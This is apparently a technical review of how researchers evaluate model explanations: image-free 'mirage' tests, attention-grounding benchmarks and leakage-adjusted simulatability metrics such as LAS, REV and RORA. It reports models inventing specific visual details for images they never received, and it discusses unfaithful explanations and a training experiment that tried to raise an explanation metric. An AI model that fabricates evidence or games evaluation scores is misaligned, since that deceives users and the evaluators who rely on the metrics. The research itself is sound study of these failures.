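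The responses were very specific. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, and each cited features that would support its answer.

This experiment is the visual counterpart of the hypothesis-only baseline for SNLI, with the picture withheld instead of the premise. Unlike labels, the written responses show that a model can produce the kind of detail people take as evidence that it looked at a picture, even when it was given none.

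Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. This figure overstates the problem because it includes the points expected from guessing, and one of the benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions. The table shows accuracy with and without images for the three models and three benchmarks with published counts. The figures in brackets are the shares of accuracy kept after subtracting chance from both scores.

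| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 → 43.8 (57%) | 65.5 → 43.9 (52%) | 76.0 → 47.9 (45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 → 44.9 (57%) | 65.9 → 49.2 (64%) | 68.0 → 49.6 (57%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 → 32.1 (25%) | 77.8 → 37.9 (31%) | 81.0 → 44.6 (35%) |

By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro depended on the images much more than its predecessor did. Its results also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that models always scored more without images than they gained from having them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

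The wording of the test also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They suggest that when a model treats the image as present, it uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who ask models to guess will probably miss some of the questions that can be answered without the image.

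Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They describe some of its explanations as indistinguishable from the reference ones. This seems to be their own impression from reading them, without a graded comparison like the one Marasović and colleagues ran with GPT-2.

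The proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but luck accounts for much of that. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on about half of the questions. The remaining questions are also biased against the models. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on what was left of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing, even though it had the images. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so any answer it repeats is wrong.

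A model that invents a description when the picture is missing may still use the pictures it does receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can recognise a mirage from the output alone when an image is present. Researchers have to compare the model's responses with and without the image. An unrelated picture makes a harder test than a missing one. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on inputs that included unrelated, blank and noisy images, and found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. Its best single detector, which uses a separate model to check whether the image matches the question, lowered the rate to 7.5% by withholding suspect answers.

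Training may be partly responsible. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that ordinary training never penalises a model for answering when the relevant image is missing. Its proposed training method eliminated mirages on blank images, but some remained when the model received the wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's scan. The model also sometimes refused to answer when the image was valid.

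### Checking where a model attends

Another approach examines the model's internal processing rather than its written explanation. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 images, with outlines marking the pixels that show each of 3,011 concepts, from colours and textures to objects, actions and spatial relations. Of about 31,400 outlines, 18,000 came from existing datasets. Software proposed the rest, and the researchers kept a proposal only if at least two of three AI models selected it. When people rated a sample of 500 of these decisions, 83% of their ratings were favourable.

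The test works as follows:

1. The model receives an image and a ready-made caption that mentions all of its marked concepts.
2. For each concept, the researchers extract the model's *attention* to each part of the image. Attention weights determine how much information the model takes from each part of its input as it processes a word.
3. They compare the resulting map with the marked pixels.

*Pointing accuracy* is how often the pixel with the most attention falls inside the outline. *Average precision* is the share of selected pixels that lie inside the outline, averaged as the selection widens from the most-attended pixels to the whole map.

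The method needs access to a model's internals, so Chen and colleagues tested open models, with 1 to 38 billion parameters. InternVL3.5-14B had the best average precision, at 31.2%, and InternVL3.5-38B had the best pointing accuracy, at 38.7%. Random maps scored 5.8% and 5.7% respectively. The models' attention is therefore far from random, but even InternVL3.5-38B's attention peaked outside the correct region more than 60% of the time.

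These scores are for captions the models didn't write. When eight of the models wrote their own, their average precision rose from 27.9% to 38.8%, probably because they mentioned things they could easily recognise. The ranking of the models stayed much the same. Across those eight models, caption quality correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well attention matched the outlines.

These maps may not show what a model relied on. Chen and colleagues define a rationale as the image evidence a model uses, but they acknowledge that attention is only a stand-in for it. A model can attend to a region without using it, or use information that attention doesn't show. A low score could therefore mean that the model used the wrong part of the image or that the map doesn't accurately show which part it used.

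The choice of method also affects the results. Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives to attention: GradCAM, which estimates how sensitive the output is to each region, and LogitLens, which translates the model's internal representation of each region into words. The highest average precision was 19.9% with GradCAM and 17.0% with LogitLens, and InternVL3.5-14B didn't rank first with either. The small Qwen3-VL-2B ranked first with GradCAM but scored 25.2% with attention, well behind the best models. The three methods can't all accurately show what the models used.

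Chen and colleagues preferred attention because its maps matched the outlines best. This reasoning assumes that models use the regions people marked, which is what the benchmark is meant to test. The outlines record where a person would expect the evidence to be, so agreement with them is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The maps may carry useful information, since models with higher scores also did better on tests for invented content (a correlation of 0.70 across 16 models). But newer or better-trained models might do well on both for unrelated reasons.

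An intervention would give stronger evidence. If a model's map highlights the traffic lights when the model processes those words, researchers could cover the lights and measure how much less likely the model is to mention them. They would also need to cover an irrelevant area of the same size, because a blank patch might disturb the model wherever it appeared.

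## Explanations that give away the answer: CoS-E, StrategyQA and the simulator metrics

Attention maps require access to a model's internals, but researchers can measure simulatability from its outputs alone. The simulator predicts the model's answer to each question twice, once with the model's explanation and once without it. In its simplest form,

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

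Suppose a simulator can predict 77 of a model's 100 answers from the questions alone. If it also sees the model's explanations, and these give sensible reasons, it predicts 91, a gain of 14 points. If each explanation says only "The answer is B", or whichever letter the model chose, the simulator predicts all 100, so explanations that contain no reasons get the highest possible gain, 23 points.

Several groups have tried to correct for this label leakage. They mostly tested their corrections on a few datasets whose human explanations also tend to give away the answer.

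### CoS-E and ECQA

Common Sense Explanations, or CoS-E, adds crowd workers' explanations to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Version 1.0 has three options per question and 7,610 training items, while version 1.11 has five options and 9,741 items. The test sets have no explanations, so researchers usually report results on the validation sets.

The later version has serious flaws. Hase and colleagues, who call it version 1.1, note that about 20% of its explanations come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted all 1,221 validation explanations by whether they gave away the answer and whether they added any background knowledge:

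| Gives away the answer? | Adds knowledge? | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 44.80% | Where to find a cheap book (a discount store): "discount shop retail shop" |
| No | No | 43.65% | Why someone would like a large house (lots of space): "This word is most relevant" |
| Yes | Yes | 6.72% | Which Spanish-speaking North American country has great coffee: "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" |
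| No | Yes | 4.83% | What isn't true of a basketball with a hole in it (full of air): "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" |

About 88% of the explanations added no knowledge. Sun and colleagues also wrote empty explanations by turning each question and its answer into a statement. They asked raters which version, if either, they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background knowledge. The raters chose neither for 92 of 100 CoS-E questions, the empty version for five and the real one for three.

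ECQA is a later set of explanations for the same questions. Its explanations are about seven times as long as those in CoS-E 1.11 and discuss why each option is right or wrong. Raters preferred them to empty statements for 73 of 100 questions. However, ECQA gives away the answer even more often than CoS-E. People who saw the explanation and the options, but not the question, picked the right answer for 78% of ECQA items and 43% of CoS-E items.

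ECQA also has an artefact in its sentence order, because the explanations always discuss the correct option first. Sun and colleagues trained a T5 model to answer the questions, giving it explanations for only 5% of the training items. It scored 93.9% with explanations in their original order but 76.7% when the sentences were shuffled. A model trained on shuffled explanations scored about 86% either way, so it no longer depended on the order. It still did far better than a model with no explanations, which scored 57.0%, and some of that improvement must have come from explanations that named the answer.

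### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, to separate an explanation's content from its disclosure of the answer. Their simulator was a T5 model with 220 million parameters, trained to predict the answers of the model under study. During training they randomly hid either the question or the explanation, so that the simulator could later make predictions from either one or both. The calculation has three steps:

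1. The simulator predicts each answer from the explanation alone. If it is right, the item goes into the leaking group. Otherwise, it goes into the non-leaking group.
2. Within each group, the researchers subtract the simulator's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it.
3. They average the two gains, giving both groups equal weight whatever their size.

In symbols,

LAS = ½ (G₁ + G₀)

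Here G₁ is the gain in the leaking group and G₀ the gain in the non-leaking group. The following invented case has the same raw gain of 14 points as the example above:

| Group | Items | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 88 | 16/90 = 17.8 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 5 | 3 | −2/10 = −20.0 points |
| All | 100 | 77 | 91 | 14.0 points |

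LAS is (17.8 − 20.0)/2, or about −1.1 points. The entire raw gain came from explanations that gave away the answer, and the others lowered the simulator's accuracy. But half of the score depends on ten items, and if the simulator had got one more of them right with the explanation, LAS would have been +3.9.

LAS also still rewards giving away the answer. If each of the 90 leaking explanations were replaced with a bare answer such as "The answer is B", the simulator would get all 90 right instead of 88, and LAS would rise. The adjustment limits the leaking group to half of the score, but within that group a bare answer still scores higher than a reason.

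By this test, about 85% of human explanations leaked the answer on CoS-E 1.0, and about 97% did on e-SNLI, which is close to the result from Camburu and colleagues' explanation-only classifier. These rates include lucky guesses. CoS-E 1.0 has three options per question, so if about 78% of explanations gave away the answer and the simulator guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 85%. Leakage is still common enough that the non-leaking group is small, at roughly 140 of CoS-E's 950 validation items.

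Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare human explanations with those from four systems built on T5. For the human explanations, the simulator predicted the human label.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI: simulator accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: simulator accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One model, explaining without reference to its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
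| One model, explaining the answer it chose | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Two models, one explaining and the other then answering | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Two models, one explaining every option and the other then choosing | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

Simulator accuracy and LAS can give opposite rankings. On CoS-E, the single model that explained its chosen answer had the highest simulator accuracy, higher even than people had, but its LAS was slightly negative. The system that wrote an explanation for every option came closest to the human LAS on CoS-E and had the highest LAS on e-SNLI. Its design resembles Kumar and Talukdar's NILE, whose classifier responded mainly to the form of the explanations. A good LAS therefore doesn't show that a system used the reasons it wrote.

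Many of the differences are also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals extended up to 4.5 points either side of the scores. When Hase and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points, the score of −15.8 in the table became −5.6 and −4.7. When they used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the simulator instead of T5, the LAS of human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1, with an interval that included zero.

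A model can also learn to raise the score. Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that let the simulator predict the answer when it also had the question, but not from the explanation alone. On CoS-E, with one training method, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% for the model that explained its chosen answer, and its LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1. That rise was not statistically significant. Only one of the method's four changes in LAS was, and it was on a different system. The experiment gives little evidence that LAS is easy to game, but the models and training were weak by current standards.

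### Comparing LAS with human judgements

Three of the researchers acted as the simulator on 600 items. For each item, one saw only the question, another saw only the explanation and the third saw both, for a total of 1,800 responses.

The researchers' leakage labels matched T5's on 78% of items, and most of the disagreements were leaks that T5 had missed. The researchers could work out the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 classified as non-leaking, so many explanations in that group do leak, at least to a person.

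Agreement was weaker on whether an explanation helped. An item scores +1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The rank correlation between T5's scores and the researchers' was 0.29. They matched on 58.5% of items, while always predicting 0 would have matched the researchers on 73%. This comparison puts T5 at a slight disadvantage because the sample deliberately included more of the unusual cases. It still suggests that LAS is unsuitable for judging individual explanations, whatever its value as an average.

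Crowd workers then rated explanations from the four systems and from people on a five-point scale. The instructions told them to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. Their ratings still followed leakage more closely than LAS:

| Dataset | Average rating, non-leaking | Average rating, leaking |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 2.44 | 2.58 |
| e-SNLI | 3.02 | 3.21 |

The strongest statistical predictor of the ratings on both datasets was whether the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone. In contrast, leaking e-SNLI explanations that corrected the simulator were rated about the same as those that made no difference, with averages of 3.18 and 3.25.

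The effect of leakage is small, under a fifth of a point, and may not indicate a problem, since good reasons often give away the answer too. But the result means that high human ratings are not evidence that an explanation does more than give away the answer.

### RQ: predicting the correct answer

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used a simpler measure that later papers call rationale quality, or RQ. It replaces the model's answer with the correct one:

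RQ = accuracy on the correct answers with the explanation − accuracy on them without it

They made this change because their experiments added noise to the models' inputs, which often left a model with no usable answer to predict. RQ has no adjustment for leakage.

The human explanations scored 7.8 points on e-SNLI, 21.3 on CoS-E 1.0 and 19.1 on CoS-E 1.11. On the same datasets, explanations from a model that wrote them before seeing any answer scored −1.6, −12.1 and −12.8, and those from a model that produced an answer and an explanation together scored −0.9, −6.2 and −6.1.

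It would be natural to conclude that the generated explanations were worse than none. But an explanation that faithfully supports a wrong answer will also lead the predictor away from the correct one. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low RQ can come from either bad explanations or wrong answers. Their published accuracies indicate how much wrong answers might contribute:

| Dataset | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy of the model that wrote them | Difference | RQ |
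|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 90.81% | −0.14 | −0.86 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 69.16% | 64.84% | −4.32 | −6.21 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 61.75% | 55.61% | −6.14 | −6.06 |

If every explanation perfectly conveyed its model's answer and the predictor always adopted it, RQ would equal the difference in the fourth column. The actual RQ scores on CoS-E are close to that difference. The negative RQ is therefore expected when a model explains its answers clearly but is less accurate than the predictor.

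### REV: information beyond a restatement

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) tried to measure what an explanation adds beyond stating the answer. For each item they created a *vacuous rationale*, which combines the question and answer in a sentence without giving a reason. For example, the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

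They then trained two evaluators to predict the answer, one from the vacuous rationale and the other from that rationale plus the explanation. The score for an item is

REV = log g(y | b, r) − log g′(y | b)

Here y is the answer, b the vacuous rationale and r the explanation. The evaluator g′ gives the probability of the answer without the explanation, and g gives it with the explanation. If the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the explanation added nothing the evaluators could use, and a negative score means it made the answer less probable.

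REV gave low scores to vacuous rationales on ECQA, while LAS and RQ gave them high ones. REV also ranked four sources of ECQA explanations in the same order as human raters, which LAS and RQ did not. The average REV score for human explanations was 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.24 on CoS-E, consistent with CoS-E's known flaws.

On e-SNLI, human explanations scored 0.075 and generated ones less than 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to explanations that follow templates instead of giving reasons, but the method may be at least as responsible. A vacuous rationale such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" reveals that the label is entailment. REV can't exceed −log g′(y | b), so if the first evaluator gives the right label a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation can add only about 0.05.

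A model whose explanations better support its answers is also not necessarily more accurate. In one test, GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's explanations had a higher average REV score (0.99, compared with 0.92 for GPT-3). Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy.

### RORA: training an evaluator to ignore leaks

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, argued that LAS, RQ and REV all remain vulnerable to leakage. Their own method tries to make the evaluator ignore the words that give away the answer:

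1. A small classifier learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The researchers measure how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset, and they mark words above a threshold as leaks. They use a small classifier because it is more likely to learn crude cues than reasoning.
2. They blank out the marked words and have a language model fill the gaps once for each possible answer. For example, "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False" in one copy, though the correct answer attached to that copy is still True.
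3. They train an evaluator on all of the copies. Since the edited words now point to different answers while the correct answer stays the same, those words are no longer reliable. An added penalty discourages the evaluator from using rules that work on some copies and not others.
4. A second evaluator learns to predict the answer from the question alone. The score compares the two evaluators on the original, unedited explanations.

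The training objective in the third step is

Σₑ Lₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Lₑ(w·Φ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1

Lₑ is the prediction error of the evaluator Φ on the copies edited towards answer *e*. The second term is large when multiplying the evaluator's output by some factor other than 1 would reduce its error on those copies. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. For each item, the final score is

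RORA = log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

Here x is the question, and Θ is the evaluator that never sees an explanation.

Deleting the marked words didn't work, because the gaps were clues too. For instance, a blank before a verb often meant the missing word was "not".

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. They compared four kinds of explanation:

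- **Gold:** relevant facts from the dataset, such as "People can ride horses."
- **Gold plus leak:** the same facts, followed by "The answer is True."
- **Vacuous:** the question and answer as a statement, such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."
- **Leaky:** only "The answer is True."

A good measure should give the first two similar scores and the last two much lower ones. LAS and RQ appear here as fractions, so 0.131 is 13.1 points.

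| Measure | Gold | Gold plus leak | Vacuous | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, with T5 | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA without steps 1 to 3 | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only the full RORA method produced the intended pattern. LAS is undefined in two columns because the simulator could predict every answer from the explanation alone. This left the non-leaking group empty, so its average gain could not be calculated. RQ and the stripped-down version of RORA gave a bare answer the same score as one accompanied by useful facts.

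On ECQA, LAS was defined but ranked the explanations wrongly. Bare answers scored highest, at 0.506, followed by vacuous statements at 0.425 and human explanations at 0.365. The RORA scores were 1.30 for the human explanations, 0.325 for the vacuous statements and 0.025 for the bare answers. CoS-E's explanations of the same questions had a RORA score of 0.398, only a little higher than the vacuous statements. This agrees with the raters who saw little difference in quality between CoS-E explanations and empty ones.

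Jiang and colleagues also had people rate how much new information the StrategyQA explanations of four language models added. RORA ranked the models in the same order as the raters, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last. RQ and the stripped-down version did too, so this ranking isn't evidence that the treatment of leaks worked. The correlation with ratings of individual explanations is more informative, at 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV.

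The leaks in these tests were easy to find, since "The answer is True" always uses the same few words. A small classifier might miss less obvious leaks. The method might also edit out words that carry a real reason, because they can predict the answer too. Jiang and colleagues expect the language model to restore most words removed by mistake when it fills the gaps. They found that rankings were stable over a wide range of settings, but penalties above 100 pushed the scores towards zero.

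RORA measures only how informative an explanation is. Jiang and colleagues note that it doesn't check whether the explanation is true or consistent.

### Should a bare answer get the best score or the worst?

RORA assumes that a bare answer should score close to zero. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, start from the opposite premise. They set out three requirements for measures of how well an explanation matches a model's answer:

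1. The model's own answer, used as the explanation, should get the highest score, because nothing can match an answer better than the answer itself.
2. Changing the meaning of an explanation should change its score, while rewording it should not.
3. The score for a bare answer should stay about the same whether the model answers well or badly.

The disagreement is about what to measure. An explanation that only repeats the answer can reasonably count as a perfect match if the aim is to check whether the explanation supports the model's actual answer, but it doesn't show why the model gave that answer. Chan and colleagues accept this limitation and conclude that research should move beyond consistency between explanations and answers.

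Good reasons can be hard to distinguish from leaks. Suppose the explanation for the coffee question is that Mexico produces a lot of coffee. This is relevant and informative, but it gives away the answer, because Mexico is the only country among the options. If the other options were Brazil and Colombia, the same sentence would still name the answer, but a less explicit reason, such as "It shares a border with the United States", would reveal it only to someone who knew some geography. Whether a reason leaks the answer therefore depends on its wording, the options and the simulator's knowledge.

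Avoiding all leakage would rule out many complete explanations. A better test is whether the explanation still helps after the explicit statement of the answer is removed, which is close to what RORA is meant to measure.

Sun and colleagues found some evidence that explanations can help without leaking. They trained a model on all of CoS-E 1.11's explanations and tested it separately on the four categories in their table. It scored 96.3% with explanations that leaked and added no knowledge, and 58.0% with those that neither leaked nor added knowledge. With the 59 explanations that added knowledge without leaking, it scored 71.2%. That is 13 points higher than with explanations that did neither, but the group is so small that the score has a margin of error of about 12 points.

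### What the simulator already knows

Chan and colleagues found that existing measures failed to meet their requirements, largely because of the simulator's pretraining. On e-SNLI, a pretrained simulator gained only 9.1 points from the model's own answer, while a simulator with the same design but no pretraining gained 54.8.

The untrained simulator did better by their criteria, but mainly because it had more room to improve. A pretrained simulator can already predict most e-SNLI labels from the sentences, so even a perfect explanation can add little. An untrained one starts much closer to guessing. The pretrained simulator's gain also differed by 33 points between the model's right and wrong answers, because it could usually predict the right ones without an explanation, so the explanations had more effect on the wrong ones.

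Chan and colleagues tried a similar comparison with five people and 50 CoS-E questions. To stop people from using their own knowledge, the researchers replaced each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "hello" became "ifmmp". The gain from seeing the model's answer rose from 51.6 points with ordinary text to 71.6 with the coded text. People could match the coded answer to an option without understanding either, so a measure can improve by these standards while the simulator reasons less.

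A simulatability score therefore depends on the simulator as well as the explanation. RORA scores also depend on the model used as the evaluator. The score for StrategyQA's gold facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381 when a larger model replaced T5. A current language model could answer most CommonsenseQA questions unaided, so it would leave less room for a gain than any of these simulators. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the simulators, their training and the questions are the same.

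### When explanations lower accuracy

Explanations can also make a model less accurate, even when people wrote them to explain the correct answers. Sun and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions without explanations, then added human explanations to the test items. They compared this model with T5 models that had also been trained with explanations. The table includes QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions about relationships such as the one between density and weight. The statements it provides as explanations are general and designed not to reveal the answer.

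| Explanations | No explanations at any stage | Explanations in testing only | Explanations in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E 1.11 | 57.0% | 46.1% | 78.5% |
| ECQA | 57.0% | 53.3% | 97.8% |
| QuaRTz | 70.9% | 38.3% | 81.5% |

The QuaRTz score of 38.3% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, although the statements were relevant and correct. The unfamiliar format must have caused much of the loss. After training with explanations, the models did much better on all three datasets. Leakage accounts for some of the improvement on CoS-E and ECQA, but the QuaRTz statements were designed not to leak the answer.

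Chan and colleagues found an even clearer case when they gave T5 models their own answers as explanations. On both versions of CoS-E, the models changed their answers about 35% of the time. The explanations only repeated the models' answers, so the extra text must have confused the models.

The choice of baseline also affects a claim in Sun and colleagues' abstract, that including only 5% of the explanations in training can improve performance by 47% on CoS-E. This is a relative increase in accuracy, from 40.7% to 59.9%, on the 59 explanations that added knowledge without giving away the answer. Both models were given explanations at test time, but the baseline had seen none in training, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of learning to use explanations rather than the benefit of having them over having none.

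*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* proposes counting both kinds of effect. Its measure, Treu, is

Treu = (A_EE − A_NN) + (A_NE − A_NN)

The first letter of each subscript shows whether the model was trained with (E) or without (N) explanations, and the second letter shows the same for testing. The first bracket is the gain when a model has explanations in both training and testing. The second, which the paper calls simulatability, is the gain when it has them only in testing. Hase and colleagues use that term for a simulator trained on explanations, so two papers can correctly report simulatability with opposite signs.

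When explanations were included in both training and testing, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 87.8% on CoS-E 1.0 and from 57.2% to 98.9% on ECQA. When they were included only in testing, CoS-E explanations lowered accuracy, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but ECQA explanations raised it substantially. The two studies used different input formats. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* introduced each explanation with the word "because", which may have been enough for T5 to treat the extra text as an explanation.

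Treu does not adjust for leakage. An accuracy of 98.9% on ECQA mainly confirms that a trained model can find the answer in the explanation.

Generated explanations lowered accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained models to write explanations in the style of CoS-E or ECQA, and gave these explanations to models trained to use generated ones. Accuracy ranged from about 36% to 47%, compared with 57.0% without explanations. The models writing the explanations weren't given the answers, so many of their explanations probably supported a wrong option. In Dhaini and colleagues' experiment on e-SNLI, generated explanations also lowered the accuracy of larger language models.

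### Useful explanations can be unfaithful

A gain in predicting correct answers is not evidence of faithfulness. Suppose the correct answer is A, but the model chooses B and then writes a convincing argument for A. The explanation contradicts the model's answer but can still get the best possible RQ. It would lower the model's LAS, because the LAS simulator has to predict B.

An explanation that helps a simulator predict the model's answer may still be unfaithful. In the pond example, the explanation about the girl would lead a simulator to "contradiction" even if the model had relied only on the word "nobody". Chan and colleagues point out that using a simulator to measure faithfulness assumes that the simulator reasons like the model under study. If the simulator were the same model, it would predict every answer without the explanation, so the explanation couldn't improve its predictions.

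In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) test the original model on a new hypothesis instead of using a separate simulator. For example, a model predicts that a premise entails "The dog is barking at the girl" and gives the explanation "The dog is an animal." They use the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis as "The animal is barking at the girl." The model should again predict entailment if its predictions follow the logic of its explanation. The explanation can't leak the label because it isn't part of the new input.

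For a contradiction, the rewritten hypothesis should become an entailment, but this works only if the explanation covers the whole conflict. For example, if the premise is "A dog is sleeping" and the hypothesis is "A cat is running", the explanation "A dog is not a cat" is correct, but the rewritten hypothesis, "A dog is running", still contradicts the premise. A model that correctly labels this a contradiction would fail the test. Sia and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each explanation is sufficient by itself.

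*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also tests explanations on new questions. Repeating the original answer helps much less in such a test, because the new question may have a different answer.

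## ERASER: scoring highlighted words as evidence

When an explanation is a set of highlighted words, researchers can test it by deleting those words and running the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the *ERASER* benchmark around this test. It combines seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. For two of them, e-SNLI and CoS-E, ERASER uses the highlights instead of the written explanations. The others cover film reviews (Movies), yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), fact-checking (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and reports of clinical trials (Evidence Inference). The average input length ranges from 16 tokens (words or parts of words) in e-SNLI to 4,761 in the trial reports.

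### Agreement, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER's first kind of score measures agreement with the human highlights. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted words that the person also highlighted, and recall is the share of the person's highlighted words that the model also highlighted. A second version compares whole passages and counts the model's passage as a match if more than half of the words covered by either it or a human passage are covered by both.

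The other two scores are meant to measure faithfulness. Both start from the probability the model gives its own answer on the full input:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(highlighted words only)

If the model relied on the highlighted words, removing them should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. High comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency are therefore both good.

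Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "positive" for the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and a person has highlighted "acting is superb". The probabilities here are invented:

| Highlighted words | Token F1 | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| "acting" | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
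| "acting is superb" | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.94 | −0.04 |

"Superb" and "acting" agree equally well with the human highlight, but removing "acting" barely changes the model's confidence. The negative sufficiency for "superb" means the model was more confident with that word alone than with the full sentence.

The two faithfulness scores can also conflict. If the review added that the script was wonderful, "superb" might still be enough for a positive prediction, but removing it would change little because "wonderful" would remain. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

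Both scores also depend on how much text is highlighted, since highlighting the entire input would give perfect sufficiency and usually high comprehensiveness. For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues therefore highlight the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

In the first ERASER experiments, the method that agreed best with people did not always have the best faithfulness scores. On film reviews, the model's attention weights matched the human highlights better than LIME, which estimates each word's importance by running the model on many copies of the text with words missing. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187, compared with 0.129). On e-SNLI, LIME did better on all three measures, and attention had worse sufficiency than a random ordering of the words (0.583, compared with 0.487).

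Human highlights are an uncertain standard. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected highlights from six groups of annotators, defined by age and ethnicity. The highlights differed systematically between groups, and the 16 models tested generally matched those of older and white annotators most closely.

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found on six datasets that human highlights don't reliably get good faithfulness scores. In one e-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying". Removing those words eliminated almost all of the model's confidence, and so did keeping only them. Carton and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't learned how the two words were related. It may also have had trouble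 with an input of two isolated words.

### Inputs the model never saw

The main objection to both scores is that they test the model on fragments, when it was trained on complete reviews. Without "superb", the example becomes "The plot is thin but the acting is", which no reviewer would write. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the input.

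Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection more precise. Deleting the words does cause the change in a particular trained model's confidence. But on inputs unlike its training data, a model's response depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. People don't expect an explanation, or a score for one, to reflect those factors.

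To fix this, they trained models on an extra copy of each example with 50% to 95% of the words randomly hidden. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with missing words.

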